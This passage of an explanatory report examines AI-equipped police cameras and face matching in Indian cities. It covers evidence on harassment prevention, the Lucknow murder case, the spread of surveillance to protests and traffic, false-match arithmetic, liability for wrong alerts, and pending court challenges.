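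Unreported incidents alone can't explain a gap that large. If 22% of the 7% went to the authorities, about 1.5% of all women did, more than 20 times the official figure. The survey probably includes remarks and stares that rarely lead to a criminal case, and police may not register every complaint. Delhi's totals could therefore fall because men committed fewer offences, fewer women complained or police registered fewer complaints.

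A programme that reduces harassment can still increase the number of reported cases. Suppose men harass 10,000 women a year in a city and 20% of the women report it, which gives 2,000 reported cases. If a campaign cuts the number of women harassed to 9,000 but persuades 30% of them to report it, reported cases rise to 2,700.

Still, if the number of offences in Delhi had stayed the same, the share registered as cases would have had to fall by 59% to produce the drop in the table's last row. That is a large change, so some of the decline may reflect fewer offences.

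### Cameras in controlled studies

Controlled studies compare places that get cameras with similar places that don't. The main review is by Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*. It combines 76 evaluations, 58 of them from Britain or the United States, using this measure:

relative effect size = (crime before / crime after, with cameras) / (crime before / crime after, without cameras)

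If crime falls from 100 offences to 90 in a street with cameras and stays at 100 in a comparison street, the relative effect size is 1.11. A value of 1 means the cameras made no difference. The table converts the review's results into percentages, using the figures given in *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023).

| Type of crime | Studies | Estimated change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
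|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 12% lower | 7% to 18% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower | 2% to 25% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower | 2% to 24% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | 5% lower | 14% lower to 5% higher |
| Disorder | 5 | 1% higher | 14% lower to 18% higher |

The result for violence is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Violent crime is the closest available category to sexual harassment, which has no category of its own.

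CCTV schemes with operators who watched live footage cut crime by 15%, while those without live monitoring had no significant effect, according to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. Lucknow's cameras had no live monitoring at night until September 2025.

Cameras combined with several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing, cut crime by 34%. Cameras on their own had no significant effect.

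Operators also need a way to summon help. Gaffney and colleagues describe English control rooms whose staff watched crimes happen but could only ring 999, where their calls got no priority.

The College of Policing rates the review's evidence on crime as very strong, but Gaffney and colleagues rate the review's quality as low, partly because it didn't assess the risk of bias in each study. The results also varied widely between studies, so an average from British car parks and American streets is only a rough guide to the effect in an Indian market.

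Any benefit may also be temporary. *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2025) followed a camera project in Newark, New Jersey, for 11 years and found a significant reduction only in car theft, and only in the third and fourth years.

### Does adding software help?

Software could make cameras more useful by drawing attention to feeds that nobody is watching. In the French trials, it detected few incidents that staff would have missed, but the trials didn't measure whether crime fell.

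Gun detectors have found some real weapons. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one American school district's system identified six firearms. However, Omnilert's software missed the gun in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in 2025.

There is more evidence for face matching. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses differences in when police forces adopted the technology, and links adoption to lower rates of serious violence and homicide. This is encouraging, but cities that bought face recognition may have improved their detective work in other ways at the same time. The study also provides little evidence about software meant to detect fights or stalking.

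Offences of violence against women and girls in Croydon fell by 21% during a six-month trial of fixed facial recognition cameras, compared with the same months a year earlier. Overall crime fell by 10.5%, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

The police gave no figures for a comparison area, so it is unclear whether crime was falling elsewhere too. They chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and crime in places chosen after a bad period often falls without any intervention.

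The cameras ran for about 101 hours, or roughly 2% of the six months, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. The arrests could still have reduced crime by removing offenders, since 61% of the offences that led to them took place in Croydon. But officers were on the street whenever the cameras were running, and their presence alone may have deterred people.

### The Hyderabad patrol experiment

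Police patrols can reduce severe harassment without any software, as Amaral, Borker and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual Harassment in Public Spaces and Police Patrols*, found in Hyderabad. They worked with the city's SHE Teams, police units that target street harassment, and randomly divided 350 harassment hotspots into three groups:

- 100 got patrols in uniform.
- 100 got patrols in plain clothes.
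- 150 got no SHE Team patrols.

The patrols ran for 24 weeks from September 2019. Teams of about three officers, including at least one woman, visited each hotspot for 15 to 20 minutes roughly three times a week. The same officers worked in uniform at some hotspots and in plain clothes at others, so differences between officers are unlikely to explain the results.

To avoid relying on police records, the researchers sent women to observe the hotspots and surrounding areas and discreetly use their phones to record any harassment they saw. The observers didn't know about the experiment, and the officers weren't aware that anyone was observing. The observers recorded 10,843 incidents. About three quarters were mild, such as ogling, catcalling and obscene gestures. The rest were severe, mostly groping but also stalking, intimidation and indecent exposure.

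Severe harassment was 27% lower at hotspots with uniformed patrols than at those with none. Women at the hotspots with uniformed patrols were also 30% less likely to move elsewhere in response to harassment. Mild harassment didn't change, and it was so common that the total didn't change either. Plain-clothes patrols had no detectable effect on either kind. Amaral and colleagues published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 with the same main result.

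The plain-clothes officers issued nearly three times as many warnings and sanctions per visit as uniformed officers, but still dealt with fewer than one in ten cases. Uniformed patrols therefore seem to work mainly by deterring men who see them. Severe harassment didn't rise in nearby streets, so the patrols apparently didn't just move it there.

Officers' attitudes help explain why mild harassment continued. In a separate test, 354 officers watched videos of harassment and other crimes, and were less willing to punish mild harassment than other offences. At hotspots where the patrolling officers took a harsher view of harassment, all types of harassment fell. Even a camera system that detected ogling perfectly would achieve little if the officers who received its alerts thought ogling didn't matter.

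The experiment also shows how police data can miss a real improvement. Severe harassment fell, but the number of calls to the police about harassment didn't detectably change. A city that judged the patrols by those calls would have concluded that the patrols had failed.

The size of the benefit is less clear than the 27% figure suggests. Amaral and colleagues estimate that five fewer women were victimised per hotspot per week, but they took 27% of all the women present, not of those who were severely harassed. The observers' counts suggest roughly one fewer severe case per eight or nine hours of observation. The observations also covered only the daytime, and the pandemic prevented a final survey of whether women felt safer.

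The study didn't compare patrols with cameras, but a city could test its software in much the same way. Lucknow has cameras at about 220 places. The police could switch on alerts at a random half of them and have observers count harassment at all of them, without telling the observers which places have alerts.

### The Lucknow murder of March 2025

The autorickshaw that passed 163 cameras in Lucknow without triggering a useful live alert was carrying a woman returning from a job interview. She had got off a bus at the Alambagh terminal at about 1:30 am on 19 March 2025 and hired the autorickshaw to take her to her brother's house. About an hour later, she phoned him in panic because the driver was taking a strange route, and the call ended with a scream. A police officer told Deccan Herald that she had also shared her live location with her brother.

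Searchers followed the location to Malihabad and found her unconscious in a mango orchard. Doctors at a hospital pronounced her dead. The driver and his brother allegedly raped and murdered her.

The autorickshaw had no number plate, but the software had no rule to flag missing plates. Police could add such a rule, but it would produce many unneeded alerts because most vehicles without plates probably aren't carrying someone in danger. The control room was closed at that hour anyway. Investigators later used the camera footage to trace the route.

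Police also missed chances to act that didn't depend on software. The woman's brother told The Wire, in the story carried by the Pulitzer Center, that the autorickshaw had no number plate and had been next to two police booths at the terminal, but nobody had stopped it. He said he called 112 repeatedly, but police began checking footage only after he and his wife reached the Alambagh police station, and the person responsible for the cameras took a long time to arrive. The orchard was 5 to 6 km from Malihabad police station, and he believes a prompt patrol could have saved her.

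The phone call and shared location were better evidence than a camera alert would have been, because they identified the victim, the threat and the place. The police had a true alert but apparently failed to act on it quickly.

A police officer gave a different account, saying that the brother reported her missing at around 4 am and that the local station formed search teams after the family contacted 112. The published accounts don't give the time of his first 112 call. If he called soon after 2:30 am, the police lost well over an hour. If he first called at 4 am, even a fast response might have come too late. The 112 call log would show when he first called.

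The police force suspended seven personnel, including the head of a police station, for dereliction of duty, according to The Week's *UP Woman kidnapped 'gang-raped' strangled in Lucknow* (2025). The suspensions support the brother's view that officers failed, but don't show that a faster response would have saved her.

Six months later, a man abducted two children in daylight from the Alambagh area. Cameras recorded him talking to them and leading them away, but again raised no alert. Technicians first blamed blind spots, then agreed with reporters that cameras covered the general area. A man walking with two children looks ordinary, so a rule that flagged him would also flag many fathers.

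These two cases show that the cameras can miss serious crimes, but not how often the cameras prevent them. If a man sees a camera and decides not to attack someone, there is no crime to record.

### Feeling safer near the cameras

Only one of the 15 or so people The Wire interviewed in Lucknow felt safer near the AI cameras. Several said most of the harassment they knew of had happened after the Safe City project began.

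The sample of 15 people is too small to estimate what the city's women think. Even with random selection, one "yes" would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The reporters didn't choose people at random, and they included trans people and sex workers, who may have more reason than most to fear the police. No one asked the same people how safe they felt before the cameras arrived.

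The interviews point to a problem with deterrence. Respondents said the police had never officially announced the AI cameras, and most had learned of them from the news, from acquaintances or by noticing them. If potential attackers know as little about the software, it can't do much to deter them, although the sight of a camera still might.

The much larger NARI survey found that about 40% of women in Indian cities felt unsafe. It ranked Mumbai among the safest cities and Delhi and Kolkata among the least safe. All three have Safe City projects, so such a project doesn't guarantee that women feel safe, but the ranking can't show whether they would feel less safe without one.

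A camera can reassure people or deter attackers even when it isn't working. An investigating officer in the murder case told The Wire that many of Lucknow's cameras were out of order, and that the authorities kept this quiet to preserve the cameras' deterrent effect. But the secrecy could put women at risk, because a woman may choose a street for its camera, believing that someone will see her if she needs help.

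## How do safety systems come to be used for other purposes?

A camera network that does little to prevent harassment can still help police catch thieves or watch a protest. Critics use the term "surveillance creep" for the spread of a monitoring system beyond the purposes, people or places that justified it. Each expansion is usually small, but it exposes new people to false alerts.

### Why a new use is cheap

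Most of the money for a safety system is spent on cameras, cables and control rooms, which can serve almost any purpose. Honeywell's contract in Bengaluru works out at about Rs 660,000 per camera, including the command centre and other equipment. Once the equipment is in place, adding another detection rule requires only software and perhaps a licence. Transport for London's trial at Willesden Green, for example, used the same station cameras for passenger safety and against fare evasion.

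Linking existing cameras to another database lets them search for more people, but it also raises the false positive rate for everyone who walks past. The News Minute's *Explained* lists published figures for the size of Delhi's face database, ranging from 20,000 to about 350,000 records. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one false match per 100 million comparisons, a crowd of 10,000 would produce about two false matches with the smallest database size and about 35 with the largest.

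Equipment bought for a special occasion also tends to stay in use. Delhi Police introduced a van called Ikshana, with eight cameras and face matching, ahead of the G20 summit in 2023. In July 2026 it was watching students at a protest, according to Brut's *Why Is Delhi Police Using AI Surveillance At The Jantar Mantar Protest?*

Some safety systems have a broad purpose written into the tender from the start. ThePrint reported that Delhi's Public Works Department wants a camera network that can detect "mob lynching, potholes, garbage dumping, dust monitoring". The department also wants face recognition, which has no obvious use in tasks such as dust monitoring. With a tender this broad, officials can add a use years later without asking for permission.

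### Delhi: from missing children to riot suspects

According to Marda (2020), in *View*, police in Delhi first used face matching to find missing children, as the Delhi High Court had directed in January 2018. Marda argues that later uses developed without legal oversight.

Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the Facial Recognition Giant Helping Bengaluru Police* recounts a trial in which the software traced nearly 3,000 missing children in four days. The trial compared photographs of children in care homes with missing-child records, rather than scanning people in the street. "Traced" may have meant only that the software had suggested a match. By August 2019, the High Court was complaining about an accuracy below 1%, and the software had trouble telling boys from girls.

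The police were already using the software on adults. According to The News Minute, the Indian Express found in 2019 that they ran it on three sets of pictures. One set showed more than 150,000 history-sheeters, and a second showed 2,000 terror suspects. The third, of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", came from footage of protests.

That December, the police used face matching at one of the prime minister's rallies to keep out "miscreants who could raise slogans and banners", Marda writes. Unlike comparing photographs of missing children, this use could have led police to turn away a supporter falsely matched to a protester, or someone correctly matched who had done nothing except protest before.

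After riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020, a match could lead to a murder charge. The officer investigating the killing of Ratan Lal, a policeman, said his team had identified every suspect with two programs, Amped FIVE and AI Vision. The footage included three private videos, each under two minutes long. Niyogi reported that by August 2025, 27 of the 29 accused had bail and one had been discharged. Bail doesn't show that a match was wrong, because courts also grant it for other reasons, such as a long wait for trial. The discharge raises more doubt about the identification, but the court may have had another reason for it.

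The home ministry told parliament in 2025 that the system operates under a police order of 9 June 2022, which allows the police to look for "suspected individuals or known criminals". The phrase is broad enough for most later uses because it doesn't limit what the individuals must be suspected of, though it doesn't obviously cover a missing child.

### Delhi: the Safe City network

The Safe City project then extended face matching to many more cameras. By August 2025, the project's database listed about 350,000 known criminals. Raja Banthia, the police head for the North district, told Niyogi that the technology helped find people wanted for serious crimes, habitual offenders and people under court conditions, as well as missing persons, women and the elderly.

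The results police announced were mainly about property crime. Between September and November 2024, face matching helped police in the North district arrest at least 70 people accused of theft and snatching. These arrests have some relevance to women, who are often the victims of chain-snatching, but the police gave no comparable figure for harassment or sexual assault.

Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) reports that police deployed more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras across Delhi, supposedly for security, when the city hosted an international AI summit in February 2026. Only 2,100 Safe City cameras were live at the time, so the figure probably includes cameras from other networks.

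The protest at Jantar Mantar in July 2026, over leaked exam papers, led to a court case involving the system. Police sources told The Pioneer that the four face-matching units were meant for people with criminal records who might "infiltrate the protest", not for ordinary protesters. The distinction is real, but the software has to scan everyone who enters to find those people.

Many students covered their faces. Some feared that police would profile them and that they would lose out on a government job as a result, and others worried that footage would reach their families. A senior officer said there were no fixed rules on how long to keep recordings, according to Brut, which cites the Indian Express. So the cameras may have discouraged some people from protesting even if they produced no false alerts.

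Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, petitioned the Delhi High Court to intervene, alleging that police filmed protesters while they ate, rested and received medical help, and threatened to send the pictures to their parents and colleges. Tushar Mehta, the government's solicitor general, answered that recording at the site was routine and that protesters filmed each other too. The court asked whether the police had a standard procedure for protest sites.

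The police reportedly identified more than 2,500 people with records, a surprisingly large number. The figure comes from the OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, so it needs checking. A list of 350,000 would cover less than 2% of Delhi's more than 20 million people. If 10,000 typical residents had attended, about 175 would have been on the list. The police may have counted the same people repeatedly, or the crowds over several weeks may have been much larger. Many of the matches could also have been false.

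Alternatively, people may have been on the list because of earlier protests. If police still use the collection of protest footage from 2019, someone who attended one demonstration could trigger an alert at the next. The alert would then seem to confirm that troublemakers were present. The police have not said what became of that collection.

In September 2026, Amar Ujala reported that the Safe City system would be able to identify 50 million faces, and that combining faces with number plates would help police reach suspects quickly. The figure is more than twice Delhi's population, so it is probably the system's capacity rather than the number of people on a watchlist.

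A watchlist of that size would hardly work, because at the same hypothetical error rate of one in 100 million, about 39% of passers-by would falsely match at least one of the 50 million people on it. Police could still use such a database to look up who somebody is by searching for the few most similar faces. Face matching would then apply to ordinary residents as well as suspects.

The expansion continued in October, when the police were planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of face recognition cameras, according to *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026). In November they prepared face-matching cameras for visitors to a trade fair, according to *AI-powered facial recognition cameras, 5,000 personnel to secure Delhi trade fair* (Rawat, 2026).

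### Delhi's traffic cameras

On 30 September 2026, a cabinet committee approved Rs 1,789.52 crore for a traffic system in Delhi, about twice the cost of Safe City's first phase. The system is separate from Safe City, but Delhi Police will run it and C-DAC will advise them. Hindustan Times' *Delhi’s new traffic system to track stolen vehicles, detect traffic jams* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 cameras are planned for the traffic system's first phase.

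Much of Delhi's project is meant to manage traffic, such as by adjusting signals and clearing a path for ambulances. The software will also detect speeding, missing helmets and drivers on the phone, and help find vehicles that are stolen, "hot-listed" or "blacklisted". Governance Now's *Delhi moves to real-time traffic management* (2026) reproduces the official release, which doesn't define the last two categories. A blacklist could include cars with unpaid fines or those belonging to people the police want to follow.

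Hindustan Times' *Delhi roads to get 2,500 AI cameras* (2026) reported that privacy advocates were concerned the cameras would serve as surveillance infrastructure. Their concern is reasonable, because a camera has to read every passing car's plate to find a stolen one. If the police keep those readings, they have a record of where people drive, and the release gives no time limit for storing them.

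The system will also follow open standards "to enable future integration". This is sensible because it keeps the police from depending on one supplier, but it also makes the traffic cameras easier to connect to Safe City or another database later. The police must evaluate each of the project's three phases before starting the next, and each evaluation would be a good time to publish how many alerts were wrong and which databases the system is connected to.

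The drivers affected have little to do with threats to public safety. Delhi has about 7.1 million active vehicles. If half of them passed one camera a day, and the software wrongly reported phone use by 0.1% of their drivers, about 3,550 people a day would be wrongly flagged, some because they had a hand to their ear. A wrong fine does less harm than a wrongful arrest, but each driver would have to pay it or spend time contesting it.

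### Indore's list of 3,200 people

Indore, a city in central India, did not have one of the eight original Safe City projects. Police there plan to install cameras at eight to ten busy places by the end of December 2026 and match faces against a watchlist of more than 3,200 suspects and habitual offenders. *Caught In A Second! Indore Police To Deploy AI Cameras* (Baba, 2026) reports that the watchlist covers offences including murder, robbery, molestation, theft and pickpocketing.

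Police first used the cameras temporarily, at a religious procession, a cricket match and other events, where they identified four people on the list. A senior officer called the trials successful and said the system would become permanent. The police plan more than 20 further systems in the next budget phase. The published results omit the number of faces scanned and the number of wrong alerts, so the four correct matches could have come with no false ones or with hundreds.

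Even perfect matching would produce many unneeded alerts. If each person on the list passed a camera once a week, the police would receive about 460 alerts a day, including some about habitual offenders who are not wanted for anything.

Indore's police also want to search the records after a serious crime to see which listed people were nearby. This could produce a useful lead, but it could also make a former pickpocket a suspect because he was shopping near the scene of a murder. Someone who isn't on the list wouldn't appear in the results, even if he committed the murder. Investigators who rely on the search may spend time on the wrong people.

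### Lucknow's crowds and people on bail

Lucknow's project was meant to prevent crimes against women and girls in public places, but the official description quoted in the Pulitzer Center story also includes a system for "monitoring the activities of citizens of Lucknow City". Drones bought under the project are meant to deter "unscrupulous elements" at rallies and at *rasta roko*, protests that block a road.

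Two of the scenarios that trigger camera alerts, road blockages and crowd formation, fit the same purpose. These alerts can also serve a safety purpose, because a dense crowd can become a crush and men sometimes use crowds as cover for groping. But the software counts people and does not identify why they have gathered. An alert about a peaceful march would be correct under the rule, and operators might send police to people exercising a right.

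Sadaf Jafar, an activist whom police arrested during demonstrations in December 2019, told The Wire that the system was designed "to keep tabs on politically active citizens". The scenarios make such monitoring possible but do not prove that it was intended. A log of crowd alerts and the police response to each would show how often the alerts concerned protests.

Two other scenarios cover people released on bail. Srinivas Kodali and the activist Amita Shireen say these scenarios violate those people's rights, and The Wire argues that they directly contravene the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Frank Vitus v Narcotics Control Bureau*. That case was about a bail condition that made the accused share his location with the investigating officer through Google Maps. The court said that using technology to keep a "constant vigil" on "every movement" of someone on bail would infringe the right to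 privacy.

Lucknow's cameras probably don't track people constantly yet. About 100 have face recognition, so they might detect someone a few times a day but miss his movements in between. The ruling's reasoning still applies if police store the sightings and combine them into a record of his movements, which becomes more complete with each additional camera. Checking a specific condition, such as an order to stay away from the victim's house, would be easier to defend. Police would need one camera near the house for that, rather than alerts on every street.

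A false match could be serious for someone on bail. If the software wrongly placed him near a witness, the police might ask a court to send him back to jail. He would then have to prove that he had been somewhere else.

### France's expiring law

France set limits on its trials of camera analytics in advance. The law of May 2023 banned facial recognition in the trials, and a decree limited the software to eight kinds of event, such as abandoned objects and crowd movements. Permission for the trials ran until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Paris Games ended.

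In early 2025, after the evaluation committee had found only limited practical value, the French parliament voted to extend the experiment to March 2027 as part of a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government's bill for the 2030 Winter Games then proposed a new period, ending on 31 December 2027.

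That date is more than two years before the Winter Games begin. If the software is meant to protect the Games, parliament will have to renew the permission again. If it isn't, the Games are a weak reason for the bill. An end date forced a public vote and gave the Council a chance to intervene, though it didn't stop the government from seeking more time. In Delhi, by contrast, the police could set the purpose of their face matching by issuing their own order.

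### Should police use every lawful tool they have?

Few people would want the police to ignore footage of a murder because the camera was bought to prevent harassment. Building a separate network for each kind of crime would waste money and put more cameras in the street. *How AI-powered Traffic Surveillance is Unlocking Safer, Smarter Indian Cities* (2025), an article hosted by the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, presents the wider use of traffic cameras for emergencies and urban safety as a benefit.

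The case for a safety system depends on its purpose. In 2017 India's Supreme Court held in *Puttaswamy* that a restriction on privacy needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, argues in its statement on the Jantar Mantar protest that any surveillance project must pass this test and use the least restrictive means. Scanning faces to find an abducted child might pass, but scanning them to find people who shout slogans might not. Marda adds that in 2019 the Bombay High Court refused to accept a bare claim of law and order as a justification.

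Public consent to one use of a safety system doesn't automatically extend to other uses. A resident may accept a camera at a dark bus stop because she hopes it will protect her, without agreeing to let it identify her at a demonstration. Many Lucknow residents had no chance to object even to the original use, because the police apparently never announced the AI cameras. The Internet Freedom Foundation says nobody carried out a privacy assessment for Delhi's Safe City project.

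The defence is more convincing for recordings than for live alerts. After a murder, detectives can ask for footage from one street and one hour. With a new live rule, the system checks everyone who passes, every day, though almost none of them is connected with a crime. Recordings carry risks too, as the riot cases show, but limiting the place and time reduces the number of people police could wrongly suspect.

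A new purpose also changes how sure police should be before they act. Suppose that needlessly checking on a child who may be missing does 1 unit of harm, and failing to find a missing child does 1,000. Under the earlier rule, police should check if the chance of a true match is above about 0.1%. Now suppose police are looking for protesters with old convictions, and that needlessly questioning a protester and overlooking someone with a conviction each do 20 units of harm. Police should then question a protester only if the chance of a true match is above 50%.

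Delhi Police said in 2022 that they treat a similarity score of 80% as a match, according to Brut. If they use that threshold for every purpose, it will be too strict for some and too loose for others. A police force that adopts the system for a new purpose would need to choose a new threshold and measure the false alerts again, because the people in front of the camera and the consequences of a mistake both change.

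## Who answers for a wrong alert in India?

If police unlawfully detain someone after a wrong alert, the government responsible for that police force is the most likely to pay compensation. But a stop can be lawful even when the alert behind it was wrong, and the person stopped may never learn about the alert.

### Six parties to one stop

Suppose a camera in Lucknow wrongly matches a shopkeeper with a man wanted for robbery. An operator accepts the match, and a patrol takes the shopkeeper to a police station, where he spends the night. The table shows who contributed to his detention and what he could do about it. The duties and remedies come from general Indian law, because no statute deals with false alerts.

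| Party | Duty | Record that could prove a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ministry | Respect constitutional rights when approving and funding the project | Approval file and any conditions on accuracy or privacy | Petition to a High Court or the Supreme Court |
| Uttar Pradesh Police | Use the system lawfully and proportionately | Orders on its use, watchlist entry, threshold, alert log | The same petition, with a claim for compensation from the state |
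| Allied Digital, the system integrator | Build and maintain what the contract specifies | Acceptance tests, fault and maintenance logs | Contract penalties for the police; a negligence suit for the shopkeeper |
| Cognitec, which supplies the face matching | Supply software that performs as promised | Test results, software version, score for this match | A negligence suit |
| Control room operator | Check the alert with reasonable care | Log of what the operator saw and decided, and how quickly | Mainly internal discipline |
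| Patrol officer | Arrest only on legal grounds and follow the arrest procedure | Arrest memo, station diary, messages on the patrol's tablet | Release by a court, a complaint, or a criminal case, which usually needs government permission |

The patrol officer has the most specific duties. Under India's criminal procedure code, an officer needs grounds such as credible information or a reasonable suspicion to arrest someone without a warrant. The officer must also display their name, write an arrest memo and bring the person before a magistrate within 24 hours. No rule as precise governs the choice of threshold or watchlist, so the blame can easily fall on the officer.

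The companies are harder to hold liable. Allied won its Rs 85 crore contract in April 2022 but has since handed the project over to the police and now only maintains it, according to the Pulitzer Center story. The shopkeeper has no contract with Allied or Cognitec, so he would have to prove that one of them was careless and that this led to his detention.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". Suppose the shopkeeper would have gone home if the threshold had been slightly higher, if the police had removed an outdated photograph from the watchlist, or if the operator had looked for another ten seconds. Each choice contributed to the mistake, but none could have caused it alone. Allied's staff could truthfully say that they installed what the tender specified, and the officer could say that the control room had already checked the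 match.

In 2020 the Delhi police refused to give the Internet Freedom Foundation details of their face matching, citing "commercial confidence, trade secrets or intellectual property". They withheld the information to protect their supplier, Innefu Labs. News18 (2020) reported that the company said it only maintained the software and had no part in how the police used it.

### What the contracts penalise

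The police can penalise a contractor without going to court, but only for failures that the contract covers. Under the penalties Citizen Matters found in Bengaluru's contract, Honeywell can lose money if a camera stays broken, but apparently not if false alerts from a working camera repeatedly send patrols to the wrong people. The closest thing to a limit on errors is the minimum accuracy required of number plate readers. Other cities' contracts may differ.

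A good contract would require the contractor to log every alert and its outcome, and would tie part of the payment to both precision and the share of staged incidents detected. A fine for each false alert would be a poor substitute, because the contractor could avoid it by raising the threshold until the system missed most real threats. The fine would also be unfair if the police had chosen the threshold.

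### Delhi's 80% rule

Whether an arrest is lawful can depend on how much a match proves. In July 2022, Delhi Police disclosed that they treat a similarity score above 80% as a positive result. The Internet Freedom Foundation obtained this information only after several refusals and an appeal to the Central Information Commission, according to two of the foundation's staff writing in The Hindu.

The police said that they treat matches scoring below 80% as "false positive" results, which need "corroborative evidence". The label is confusing because the police apparently may still investigate the people matched. It also suggests that a match above 80% needs no other evidence.

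As with any similarity score, 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person, because that chance also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, and the software gives a score above 80% to 90% of those on the watchlist and to 0.1% of everyone else:

| People in the crowd who are on the watchlist | Correct matches | False matches | Chance that a match is correct |
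|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | About 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.9 on average | About 10 | 8% |

The software and the threshold are the same in every row.

Critics have misread the 80% figure too. An expert quoted in National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* correctly says that it measures similarity between photographs, but then infers a 20% margin of error. The error rate could be far higher or lower. To justify the figure, the police would have to test their own software on Indian faces in ordinary street footage and publish the results.

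The confusion matters because officials rely on these tools in serious cases. One Delhi officer described the percentage to Niyogi as the "likelihood of a match". Amit Prasad, the special public prosecutor in the case over the killing of the policeman Ratan Lal, told the Delhi High Court that Amped, one of the programs used, "is sufficient to confirm the identity of the correct individual". One of the accused has asked the court to discharge him, and the court has told the police to provide a sustainable argument in response.

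The 80% figure is more than four years old, and the police may have changed it. A petition before the Supreme Court asks the judges to make the police disclose the threshold they used at Jantar Mantar in 2026.

### The privacy judgment of 2017

Even if each arrest follows the rules, the system that produced the alert may be unconstitutional. In *Puttaswamy*, nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right. A restriction on that right needs a legal basis (legality), a legitimate aim (need) and proportionate means. One judge separately required safeguards against abuse.

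The right also applies in the street, although people may expect less privacy there than at home. JURIST's student commentary *Emotion Tracking and Intrusive Policing* applied the tests to Lucknow's plan for cameras that read facial expressions. It accepted preventing harassment as a legitimate aim, but argued that the plan failed the legality test because no law clearly authorised it.

False alerts matter most when a court assesses proportionality, because it can't weigh a system's benefits against its intrusions without knowing how many innocent people the system flags. Indian police rarely publish that number. The court would also ask whether something less intrusive would work. In Hyderabad, uniformed patrols reduced severe harassment without scanning anyone's face. That is useful evidence for someone challenging a system in court, though nobody has compared those patrols with cameras.

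### Does existing law authorise face matching?

Officials have given at least three different legal bases for face matching. The home ministry once cited a 2009 Cabinet note, which Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes as a procedural document rather than a law. Panoptic's *Delhi Police* reports that in February 2020 the police cited the High Court's decision on missing children, but said in the same reply that they used the software for investigations. In 2025 the ministry cited the police's own order of June 2022.

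The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 lets police take photographs and other measurements from people who have been convicted or arrested, among others. A picture on a watchlist may have been taken under this power. The Act is a much weaker basis for scanning everyone who walks past a camera, as Rahim (2026) argues in *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*. The Act is also under challenge in the Supreme Court.

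Tushar Mehta, the solicitor general, defended the practice in court in August 2026. He said face matching "only captures hardened criminals" whose details are in national crime records, and that officers investigate a match before acting, according to Live Law's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026). Opposing counsel replied that the police collect everyone's picture and that no law governs what they do with it.

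Both descriptions can be accurate, since the software scans everyone to find the people on its list. But Mehta's defence doesn't help someone like the shopkeeper, who only looks like a person in the crime records. Mehta's assurance about investigation would be a safeguard if officers always followed it, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 reply, which mentioned corroboration only for scores below 80%.

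The best argument for relying on existing law is that officers have always compared faces in the street with pictures of wanted people, and courts can still review any arrest. In November 2025, the government took a similar view of AI in general, concluding in its AI governance guidelines that India didn't need a separate AI law for now. But arrest law doesn't determine who goes on a watchlist, how similar two faces must be, how long police keep the scans or whether anyone tells the person. *Surveillance without statute*, an opinion column by Akshat Singh, mainly objects that officials decide such matters at their own discretion.

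The News Minute reported in July 2026 that India had no dedicated law on facial recognition. As of early December, Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law or a general law on AI.

### The court challenges

S.Q. Masood, a social activist in Hyderabad, brought the first Indian case against police face matching, according to The Star's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* (2022). During a Covid lockdown, police stopped him in the street, told him to remove his mask and photographed him over his objections. He sent the city's police chief a legal notice, got no answer and sued in December 2021. Bar and Bench's date for the stop, May 2019, must be wrong if it happened during a lockdown.

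Masood fears that the police ran his picture through the software, but he has no way to check. He doesn't say that it misidentified him. His petition had to rely on news reports because the authorities had refused information requests about the system. He asked the Telangana High Court to ban the technology and to suspend its use until it decided the case.

In January 2022, the court asked the state to respond. Jha (2023) reported in *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it* that the police commissioner, C.V. Anand, replied that face matching was entirely legal and that the police did not use it "covertly and non-consensually". That denial is hard to reconcile with Masood's account of the stop. Nearly five years after Masood sued, the court does not appear to have ruled.

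The Supreme Court may decide the question first. According to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), A.A. Rahim, an opposition member of the upper house, filed a petition in July 2026 over the surveillance at Jantar Mantar, and the judges agreed on 13 August to hear it alongside earlier cases. He wants the court to stop the police from using face matching at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law. His factual claims are untested.

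Rahim also names two suppliers as respondents: CP Plus, which supplied the Ikshana van, and Dimension NXG, which makes smart glasses with face matching. He asks the court to order both to disclose their contracts and any data they hold. If the court agrees, the companies would have to answer directly rather than through the police.

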